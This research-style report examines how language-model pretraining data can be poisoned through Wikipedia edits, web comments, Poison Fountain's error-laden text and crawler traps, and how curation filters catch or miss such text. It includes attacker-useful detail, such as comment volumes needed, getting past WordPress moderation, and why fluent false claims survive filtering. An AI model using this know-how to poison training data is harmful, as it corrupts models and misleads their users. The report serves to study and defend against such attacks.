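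Frontrunning is much better suited to narrow attacks. If 6.5% of edits succeeded, an attacker would need only about 3,850 attempts to get 250 poisoned articles into a dump, about as many as some backdoor experiments required. Carlini and colleagues had such attacks in mind when they called frontrunning practical. They didn't test whether it would make a model worse overall.

General harm is more plausible in a language with little other text online. Multilingual datasets often rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, and a multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. If Wikipedia supplied half of a model's text in some language and an attacker poisoned 8.2% of that edition (the median estimate), about 4% of the model's text in that language would be poisoned. The attacker would also have far fewer articles to edit. But the attack would mostly make the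 model worse in one language, and a developer who tested it only in English might not notice.

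## Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a single website, and it makes up only a small part of most new training sets. Comment sections are spread across the whole web, and many of them let a stranger add text to a page without buying a domain or waiting for a particular hour. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf and colleagues estimate how often text in a public comment section would end up in training data. They multiply three probabilities:

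inclusion probability = chance that a page accepts comments × chance that the text is captured × chance that it passes curation

For the first, they sampled 181,857 pages and found that 3.4% carried comments. They then simulated adding comments to pages and ran the results through the pipeline behind Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Together these give:

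3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

This probability is for a page picked at random, and most pages don't accept comments. An attacker would target only those that do, for which the estimate is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the data, as many as some backdoor experiments needed, would take comments on about 6,300 such pages. That is more than the roughly 3,850 Wikipedia edits needed for the same result, but the comments don't have to be timed to the hour.

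The wording of a comment seems to make little difference to whether it survives filtering. Graf and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 write comments, run them through the curation tools and revise them over several rounds using the results, but survival didn't improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. A page with a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold.

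The comments in this test were meant to spread false claims, defame public figures, or confuse a model about its own identity with lines such as "I am ChatGPT". Graf and colleagues class only the last aim as degrading the model's quality, and even that is much narrower than making a model worse at everything.

### Moderators and other obstacles

The researchers set up local copies of WordPress, a program for running blogs and other websites, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites or their users. They posted comments on these copies with three automated methods. All three worked without logging in, and a test comment came through text extraction intact. But a local copy has no independent owner who might delete the comment.

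The formula leaves out moderation, which could matter a great deal. In a larger part of the December 2025 crawl, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comment systems and found WordPress on 85.2% of them. WordPress' *Settings Discussion Screen* describes an option that holds a comment for approval unless its author's email address matches that of an earlier approved comment. WordPress' *Options* lists this as on by default, along with an email to the owner whenever someone comments. An attacker could get past the check by first posting something harmless, but would have to do this on each site. If owners approved one comment in ten, the 4% would fall to 0.4%, and 250 poisoned documents would take 63,000 comments.

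Spam filters would stop some of the rest. WordPress comes with one called Akismet, though the owner has to turn it on. Akismet's *The spam filter WordPress ships with* reports more than 574 billion pieces of spam blocked so far. It is hard to say how well such a filter would work against poison. Ordinary comment spam often contains links, and WordPress by default holds any comment with two or more for moderation, but someone trying to influence a model doesn't need links.

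The three numbers also don't include the chance that a crawler returns to the page after the comment goes up. If it never returns, the comment can't reach the archive.

The estimate also comes from one curation pipeline, and the choice of text extractor affects which pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same raw pages through three extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. The total amount of text varied less, ranging from 124 billion to 193 billion tokens in one comparison. An attacker who posts on thousands of sites might therefore get roughly similar results with another extractor, but one who relies on a few chosen sites could lose nearly all of their comments. Commercial developers may also use different crawlers and filters, so the 4%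 is a rough guide at best.

### Advertisements don't reach the text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get text into archived copies of other people's pages, although it looks easier than posting comments because anyone can pay an ad network. They examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, and 92.9% were empty placeholders. The slots were empty because ad networks fill them when a visitor's browser runs the page's JavaScript, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. A few slots contained image banners, but none contained a text advertisement.

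The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them loaded the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% put text directly on the page, but none of it came from advertisers. About two thirds was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advertisement for a slot, and the rest was stray code. The study didn't cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner chooses to publish. Unlike the advertisements in these slots, comments are usually plain text in the page itself, so both kinds of crawler collect them.

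### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps claims

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. *ReScraper* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that rewrites about 30% of its pages, deletes 25%, and edits or keeps the rest. To test whether poison would survive rewriting, Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

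| Poison | What had to survive | Pages tested | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

The unsafe answers survived in 70% of pages, but the rewriting usually removed the trigger, which a backdoor also needs. Paraphrasing is meant to keep a passage's meaning and improve its form, so it discards random characters but keeps fluent false statements.

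Rewriting web pages helps protect a model from gibberish in comments, but less so from fluent false claims. If the developer doesn't rewrite a page, other filters may still catch the gibberish.

### Planting a preference for a brand

Because natural claims survived best, Graf and colleagues used them in their training experiments. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 20 short exchanges in which someone asks which is better in some respect, such as driving on rough roads, and the answer favours the first of the pair. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which these exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

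They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured brand. Models trained on clean data did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table gives the average increase across the three pairs, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. "Tuned" models also went through instruction tuning, a later stage that trains a model on example conversations.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.001%, tuned | 0.01%, tuned | 0.1%, tuned |
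|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even one poisoned token in 100,000 shifted the preference, and larger models shifted more. A hundred times as much poison had far less than a hundred times the effect. In the largest model, the increase went from 11.2 points to 19.0.

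Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining increase was about 2 to 3 points at every poison rate. Differences this small may be partly noise, and it isn't clear what would happen in the far larger models that companies sell.

The exchanges behind the table's results labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", which would look odd under a blog post and which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried less conspicuous exchanges with no labels, at 0.1% poison. The largest model's preference rose by 18.2 points before tuning, but the attack had no visible effect after tuning, when the preference was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

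These experiments measure a planted preference, not general quality. A model that favours Citroen over Renault can be just as good as before at arithmetic, translation or predicting ordinary text. Few web pages compare the two brands directly, so there was also little clean text to counteract the poison. A shift of 11 points from 0.001% poison therefore gives no reason to expect measurable damage to the model's other abilities at that rate.

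### How much poison comments could supply

Comments could supply more poison than Wikipedia, but they still form a small part of the pages they appear on. Suppose that an attacker managed to comment on every page that accepts comments, and that those pages passed the filters as often as other pages do. About 2.4% of the documents in the final web data (3.4% × 71.9%) would then contain a poisoned comment. If each comment added 50 tokens to a page of 1,000, the poison rate would be:

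2.4% × 50/1,000 ≈ 0.12% of tokens

That is only slightly above the highest rate in the brand experiments. The September 2026 crawl has 2.17 billion pages, so this would take about 74 million comments, all of which would have to get past moderators. Longer comments would raise the rate, but they would also be easier to notice and would affect a page's quality score more.

### Treating comments differently from articles

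Graf and colleagues propose three defences for developers. The first is comment-aware extraction, either removing comments before processing a page or filtering them separately. Some of the tools for this already exist. Resiliparse, the extractor used in the study, has a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content, described in *HTML2Text*. Trafilatura, another common extractor, includes comments by default but can leave them out. *AICC* (2025) uses a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or boilerplate, and a developer could presumably train a similar model to recognise comments. However, removing all comments would also discard useful discussion, such as corrections to an article or answers to readers' questions.

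The second is a provenance check, which considers where a text came from as well as how it looks. A developer could give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or flag them for inspection. Blocking whole sites is a much worse option here than it is against propaganda sites, because a hostile comment may sit under a good article that would be lost too. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which DFRLab found in Common Crawl, publishes on its own websites, so a developer can exclude those without losing anything of value.

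The third is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Genuine readers also comment between crawls, so a new comment is only weak evidence of an attack. Comparing copies across many sites would give better evidence, because a sudden increase in similar comments would stand out. This method doesn't work for pages that the archive has saved only once.

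Website owners can also make posting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can comment, or using software that flags repetitive comments. Spam annoys their readers, so they have reason to do this even if the spam never reaches a model. Because so many pages with comments use WordPress, stricter settings there could protect a large share of them.

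## Poison Fountain and crawler traps: text made to be scraped

Website owners can publish anything on their own sites, while people who comment on other sites risk having moderators delete their text. Some owners now detect AI companies' crawlers and serve them machine-generated text that human visitors never see. Data-poisoning services such as Poison Fountain supply fluent text and code with deliberate errors, hoping that models will learn from it. Crawler traps such as Nepenthes and Iocaine serve near-nonsense, mainly to waste crawlers' time or keep them away from the real site.

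The most detailed evidence on these tools comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, in which Yage Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts for actions against AI. They found 3,312 such actions, of which 151 involved data poisoning and 64 involved crawler traps. Posts mentioned Poison Fountain 64 times, Nepenthes 8 times and Iocaine 3 times. Nightshade and Glaze, which alter pictures to interfere with image models, had more than 440 mentions each. The Reddit counts may understate interest in the text tools, since Iocaine's developer mostly discusses it on other social networks.

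### Poison Fountain's aims

Poison Fountain became widely known on 11 January 2026, when The Register published a report based on an anonymous insider's account. In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) relays the insider's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. According to Red Hot Cyber, the project has five members, only some of whom work for such companies.

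The project's website endorses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider told The Register that nobody can stop the technology because it has already spread worldwide, and that the only remaining option is to use weapons such as Poison Fountain.

Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to October 2025 research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that a small number of documents can change a model's behaviour. But that research concerned backdoors, so it is weak evidence that Poison Fountain could make models worse in general.

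A website owner who joins the project forwards crawlers' requests to the Poison Fountain service, which generates a new document each time. The developer can change the poison for every participating site at once, and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. The project seems to depend heavily on this one person, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum.

Critics question the strategy as well as the technique. In *Poison Fountain*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter saw no way that poisoning would ever make leading AI developers give up. Another replied that any period in which AI is worse allows more time for serious action. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, a feature from August 2026, warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". A poisoned model that wrote faulty code would harm its users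 as well as the company that made it.

### Mazes for crawlers

In January 2025, a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released Nepenthes, a crawler trap named after a genus of carnivorous pitcher plants. Each page loads slowly on purpose and links to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link never reaches the end. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, site owners can use it to hide real pages among the fake ones or to waste AI companies' resources. Aaron B's website warns that the code is deliberately malicious and invites people who want to see AI models "burn" to let crawlers fill their own disks with rubbish.

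Nepenthes generates its pages with a Markov chain. The program counts how often each word follows another in some source text, then chooses each new word at random in those proportions. Neighbouring words therefore fit together, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

Iocaine, named after an undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*, also uses a Markov chain. Its developer, Gergely Nagy, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that he wrote it because aggressive crawlers were threatening to take his websites offline. The documentation for the first version, 1.0.0, says that iocaine only generates garbage and doesn't try to slow crawlers. By version 3.5.1, the documentation describes a defence that reduces the load from crawlers.

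Nagy reduces his server's load by answering unwanted requests with fake pages. He explained that when he returned error messages, some crawlers came back in disguise, while those that received a normal-looking page behaved better. The fake pages also help him identify crawlers, even those that look exactly like a person's browser. Each fake link contains a string that appears nowhere else on his site, so any visitor that requests one must have got the address from the maze. The nonsense is useful to Nagy whether or not any model learns from it.

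Nagy also believes that Iocaine's text ruins models. He cited the Anthropic research as showing that about 200 bad pages among a million could make a model useless, and asked what the roughly 30 million he was serving each day would do. This overstates the result, which depended on a consistent trigger that a model could learn, because Iocaine's random text has no such trigger.

Someone claiming to run an AI company said on Hacker News that crawlers can easily avoid these traps. Aaron B told 404 Media that several million lines of access logs suggested otherwise, even for Google. The logs are good evidence that crawlers enter the traps, but not that anyone kept the pages for training.

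Zhang and colleagues tested the trap by crawling their own copy of Iocaine and an ordinary site with similar pages. The ordinary site's crawl ended after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request revealed about four new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped at their limit of 1,500 requests. A crawler without a limit would never finish, but any cap on requests per site would end the crawl.

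Reddit users also disagreed about whether curation filters would remove the text. Of 43 threads with testable claims about these tools, 11 included claims that the text would pass and 16 included claims that it would not. Both sides were partly right, because nearly all of Poison Fountain's code passed a public curation pipeline but few pages from Nepenthes or Iocaine did.

### Errors in Poison Fountain's documents

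In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, about half of them code and half prose. Most of the prose resembled technical documentation, and some resembled news. Three researchers checked 322 documents by hand for references to programming functions that don't exist, misuse of real functions, false factual claims and broken logic. They called a document defective if at least two researchers found any of these problems in it.

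By this standard, 219 of the 322 documents (68.0%) were defective, including 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the prose. Of the prose documents, 62.7% had broken logic, the most common problem, and 41.8% stated an invented fact. Of the code documents, 57.9% misused a real function and 56.7% had broken logic.

The errors can be hard to spot. In one program, every command is real, but the code saves a value only when there is none to save. A baseball report mentions the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Some programming advice says a feature requires Python 3.20, but there is no such version and the feature arrived in 3.11.

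The 68% figure is the share of documents with at least one defect that the researchers agreed on, not the share of the text that is harmful. The typical code document is 130 lines long, so even in a defective one, most of the tokens may be what a good programmer would write. The researchers didn't hand-check ordinary web pages or code in the same way, and those contain mistakes too, so it is hard to say how much worse this text is than normal training data.

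A developer might try to find the errors by having a language model read each document. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same criteria as the human judges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three human judges had scored 0.92 among themselves on a similar measure.

| Judge | Documents called defective | Same verdict as the humans | Kappa |
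|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (261 documents) | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Human majority | 68.0% | | |

Several models came close to the human total but flagged different documents. They agreed with people more on invented facts and functions, which a reader can check one at a time, than on broken logic and misused functions, which require following the whole document. Some of these models are small or fairly old, so a stronger one might do better, but using it to read every document in a dataset of trillions of tokens would be expensive.

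### How much reached Common Crawl

Most companies don't reveal what their crawlers collect, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, which publishes its index and saved pages. They started with 173 candidate addresses and kept the eight that Reddit users had publicly identified as serving generated text. They then downloaded every saved page from these eight to check its contents.

Three of the eight had tool output in the six crawls from January to June 2026. The third, a trap that a blogger had built for a personal website, also used a Markov chain.

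| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Blogger's own trap | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's trap reused a small set of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 different documents. The other five addresses failed for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so the archive saved the page without the text.

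The total leaves out most of the Iocaine text that the researchers found. The table excludes another 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Nagy because no Reddit post in the study had identified those sites. Including these documents brings the total to 4,917, of which 88.5% came from Iocaine and 0.3% from Poison Fountain.

These numbers are tiny beside the archive. The June crawl alone contained 2.10 billion pages, according to Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat (2026), in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, and January's had 2.30 billion, according to Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre. Six crawls of 2.1 billion pages make 12.6 billion. The 704 captures are about one in 18 million of those, and Poison Fountain's 14 are one in 900 million. With Nagy's sites included, the share of documents is:

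4,917 / 12.6 billion ≈ 0.00004%

That share is about 1/25 of 0.001%, the lowest poison rate at which Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one brand over another. Curation would change the share by removing both poison and ordinary pages.

A page in Common Crawl still has to get into a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues looked for the tools' output in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset filtered from Common Crawl. FineWeb's data ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of the three sources in the table, only Nepenthes could have been there. Common Crawl had saved 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze in four crawls in 2025. The researchers searched the FineWeb documents from two of these crawls and found one of the 36 maze pages those two had saved.

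The page certainly came from the maze, because its timestamp matches the archived copy to the second. It mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with a confidence score of 98.5%. This shows that trap text can end up in real pretraining data, but the page was one document among more than 443 million, and no one would expect it to measurably affect a model.

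### Private crawlers and copies on other sites

AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may have collected much more. 404 Media reports that OpenAI's training crawler once requested pages from an endless "content farm" more than three million times in a day. At 30 million a day, Nagy's fake pages would total 900 million in a month, more than 40% of the number of pages in a full Common Crawl release.

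Those 900 million requests can't be counted as training documents, because many different crawlers made them, and in one large wave the crawlers were trying to download images. A company that noticed the problem could also drop everything from Nagy's sites without judging each page. Outsiders can't tell which companies have noticed, or how many pages they kept.

Poison Fountain is harder to exclude because its text can appear on any participating website. All 14 captures come from the project's own address. Zhang and colleagues also checked one independent site that used the service and found no record of it in the archive, but had no complete list of such sites. The same gap affects the figures for traps, since every site where they found output belonged to the tool's developer.

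They tried to find copies elsewhere by searching for distinctive strings, such as invented function names. This failed because the service writes a new document for every request. Each error they confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, so a web search for it would lead only to the original. The strings that did recur were harmless material from the service's sources, such as licence text and real function names, which also appear on many ordinary pages.

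They then tried flagging names that were missing from a large sample of real code. In a test on other real code, this method wrongly flagged 61.5% of the names.

Poisoned code might also reach models without a web crawl, since developers of code models collect files from public repositories. A tool called Slopinator packages it as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these projects exist or whether any are in a training dataset.

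### No model trained on the output

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the text they collected, and it seems no later study has either. Halder and colleagues used gibberish and text that switches language in their pretraining experiments, which are quite different from a fluent program with one reversed condition.

The closest evidence for code comes from *Train in Vain* (2026), which tests a way for owners to protect code from unauthorised training. The method alters programs so that they still work but are less useful to learn from. The researchers used the altered programs for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. At a poison rate of 10%, the resulting models were clearly worse at writing code. For one of them, StarCoderBase, a rate of 1% reduced performance to about the level before fine-tuning.

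This suggests that a small amount of bad code can cancel the benefit of fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the same amount would do damage in pretraining, where the model sees far more good code. How the code is altered also matters, because some models fine-tuned on code altered in other ways did better than those fine-tuned on clean code. Poison Fountain supplies code with faulty logic rather than disguised working programs, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

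## What deduplication and quality filters removed

A page saved by Common Crawl still has to get through a developer's curation pipeline. Developers built these pipelines to remove ordinary web rubbish such as menus, spam and copied pages, and paid little attention to deliberately planted text. The filters catch some of it anyway, because much of it looks like ordinary rubbish.

### Extraction, language and simple rules

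For Olmo 3, a well-documented recent example, Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 crawls from Common Crawl, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2024, and used Resiliparse to extract the main text of each page. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text files, but these contain too many menus and other leftovers. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained one billion-parameter model on the ready-made files and one on the output of each of three extractors. The first scored 40.6% on a set of benchmarks, and the other three scored between 44.0% and 44.7%.

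Ettinger and colleagues then used simple rules to drop pages whose addresses contained banned words, pages that were very short or very long, pages with too few letters and digits, and repetitive pages. They also deleted stock phrases such as "read more" and lines with too many numbers. A small classifier estimated the probability that each remaining page was in English, and they kept those above 0.65. C4, an older dataset built from a 2019 crawl, excludes any page that contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

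The length rules removed 40% of Olmo 3's pages. The rules on symbols removed another 22%, and the rules on repetition 13%. The English check removed only 2.4%, partly because it ran after most pages had been removed.

| Olmo 3's web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| After text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| After simple rules and the English check | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
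| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used at least once in the pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 applying the rules, checking for English and scoring quality, which is less than five cents per million pages. Every method of checking whether a page is true costs far more.

### Finding exact and near copies

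Web data contains a lot of repeated text, because crawlers revisit pages and websites copy each other. Developers find exact copies by comparing hashes of the documents' text, and they keep one document for each hash. In Olmo 3's pipeline, this removed two thirds of the documents that remained after earlier steps.

Near copies have different hashes, so they need another method. Developers usually break each document into overlapping sequences of words and compare the two sets of sequences. The Jaccard similarity of sets A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in total:

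J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "The museum opens every day at nine" and "The museum opens every day at ten" each have five three-word sequences. They share four, and each has one of its own ("day at nine" and "day at ten"). That makes six different sequences, so the similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. A single change matters much less in a long document. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word page usually affects five of its 996 five-word sequences, so the similarity is 991/1,001, or about 0.99. A copied article with one planted error therefore counts as a near copy of the original.

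Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash, the standard shortcut, uses a hash function to turn each word sequence in a document into a number, then keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number if it comes from a sequence they share, which happens with probability J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers that a program can compare quickly.

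Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two documents as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

This gives a 5% chance of a match at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. Other developers choose different cut-offs. Ettinger and colleagues aimed for 0.80, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company JD.com, gives 0.9.

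MinHash works especially well on templated text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives two examples: licences that differ only in a few names, and placeholder text that search-engine spammers repeat across websites. MinHash does much less about short comments on many different pages. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not change how many of their planted comments survived, which averaged under 40 words each.

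### Which copy to keep

When Ettinger and colleagues found a group of near copies, they kept the one that Common Crawl had saved most recently. If an attacker posts a poisoned comment under an old article, the new version of the page may therefore replace the clean one. But if Common Crawl saves the page again after a moderator deletes the comment, that copy may replace the poisoned one.

Ettinger and colleagues split the data into 32 parts and looked for near copies only within each part, so up to 32 copies of a page with thousands of near copies could remain. They later deleted most repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words of English, which removed 14% of the remaining text. This second step would catch a long passage pasted into many pages, but not a short comment.

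Removing more copies doesn't always improve the data. Penedo and colleagues removed near copies across all 96 of their crawls at once, which cut up to 90% of the oldest crawls. When they trained models on text from a 2013 crawl, the text they had kept was worse than the text they had removed. The kept text contained more adverts and disconnected lists of keywords. Pages with many copies are often ones that people found useful, and text that appears only once includes a lot of junk.

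Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each crawl separately. This improved the models, but it also lets a page appear in FineWeb once for every crawl that saved it. A poisoned page that stays online for a year could appear several times.

Deduplication also does little to ensure that the remaining text is good. In the pipeline described in *CuraWeb* (2026), removing pages with similar meanings raised the average quality score only from 0.300 to 0.302. Filtering for valuable content then raised it to 0.436.

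### Training a classifier to score quality

Many pipelines use a trained classifier to judge quality. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared methods of filtering web data, trained one on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of answers to instructions and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The other half were ordinary web pages. The classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good examples, and the project kept the top 10%. Models trained on those pages scored 41.0 on the project's main measure, compared with 38.7 for models trained on the top 20%.

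Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier in much the same way, but added chatbot conversations to the good examples. They ranked pages within each of 24 topics and used the ranking to decide how often each page appears in training. In one of their examples, they leave out the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times, so a poisoned page that scored in the top 5% would be repeated too.

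### Poisoned code passed almost as often as ordinary code

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tests these methods on real poison. Zhang and colleagues reproduced four public pipelines and ran the output of Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine through them, along with ordinary text and code. For code, they used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of models trained on files from public repositories.

Of 1,003 code documents from Poison Fountain, 93.6% passed filtering, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack, a collection of code that others had already curated. The difference between Poison Fountain and GitHub is small enough to be due to chance.

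The pipeline removes near copies, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, but it doesn't check whether a program does what it should. Almost all of the poisoned code (99.7%) was syntactically valid. It also had fewer references to missing libraries than The Stack (3.0% compared with 10.0%).

In the code that Zhang and colleagues had checked by hand, 65.2% of the documents that passed the pipeline were defective, compared with 66.5% before filtering, so the pipeline did essentially nothing to separate good code from bad. This result applies only if someone first uploads the poisoned code to a public repository.

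### Pass rates for text need a baseline

For text, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, the dataset from the DataComp-LM project. They tested 968 prose documents from Poison Fountain and 2,000 pages from each version of the crawler traps. They ran Nepenthes twice, once with books as its source text and once with web pages.

| Text | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM |
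|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's pipeline passed 0.1% of Poison Fountain documents, but it also passed only 0.2% of raw pages and 1.2% of documents that FineWeb had already accepted. Because it rejects almost everything, the low pass rate doesn't show that it recognised the poison. The 0.1% is also only about one document.

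The raw pages are an imperfect baseline for the FineWeb and C4 filters, because only 28.1% of them were in English. Of the raw pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb therefore removed a larger share of Poison Fountain's prose than of ordinary English pages, while C4 removed similar shares of both.

FineWeb's lower rate doesn't mean it detected the errors. Most of the prose imitates technical documentation, and one simple rule about the characters in a page's words accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Real documentation fails this rule even more often, and FineWeb passed 0.3% of it, compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain prose written in that style.

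Only 27 of the hand-checked prose documents passed FineWeb, and 23 of them (85%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of defective documents, but there is no sign that it lowered it.

The results for other kinds of poison are similar. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the Dolma 3 filters, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments. Zhang and colleagues also tested poisoned data from three earlier attacks, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean versions.

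### Why fluent errors can score well

Two quality classifiers scored Poison Fountain's prose higher than ordinary web text. When Zhang and colleagues used DCLM's classifier without the steps that come before it, 42.6% of the prose scored above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, uses a different classifier that scores pages from 0 to 5. Poison Fountain's prose averaged 1.21 and ordinary FineWeb documents averaged 1.14. Both averages are well below the usual cut-off of 3, so this classifier would reject a typical document of either kind.

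A likely reason is that these classifiers measure resemblance. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of the DCLM type would give a document x the score:

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of finding document x among the good examples, and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it among ordinary web pages. If a style of technical explanation is three times as common among the good examples as on the web, a page in that style would score 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Changing a version number in the page from 3.11 to 3.20 would hardly affect the score, because the style would stay the same.

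Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure the quality of the text itself. If so, a model trained on high-scoring text should do better even on low-scoring text, because cleaner data is easier to learn from. They found this pattern when they mixed clean documents with deliberately corrupted ones, but not when they sorted real pages by classifier score. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect style and subject. The classifiers are still useful, since models trained on high-scoring pages do better on benchmarks.

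Quality classifiers may also favour machine-generated text because of the good examples used to train them. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier whose 200,000 good examples include 190,000 written by a language model, such as textbooks and blog posts. Fluent poisoned text from another language model could easily resemble them.

Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings have a similar weakness. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that three educational classifiers changed their scores when a page's style changed but its information stayed the same. They also asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria as the language model, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower. They had chosen pages where style affected the score most, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

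### Most crawler-trap text failed, for different reasons

Pages from the standard traps passed the filters less often than Poison Fountain's, at rates between 0% and 6.7%. Iocaine's pages contain titles, links and strings of words, but no article. FineWeb's text extractor found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 pages, leaving one page to filter. In DCLM, the language check removed 93.9% of Iocaine's pages and the simple rules removed the rest.

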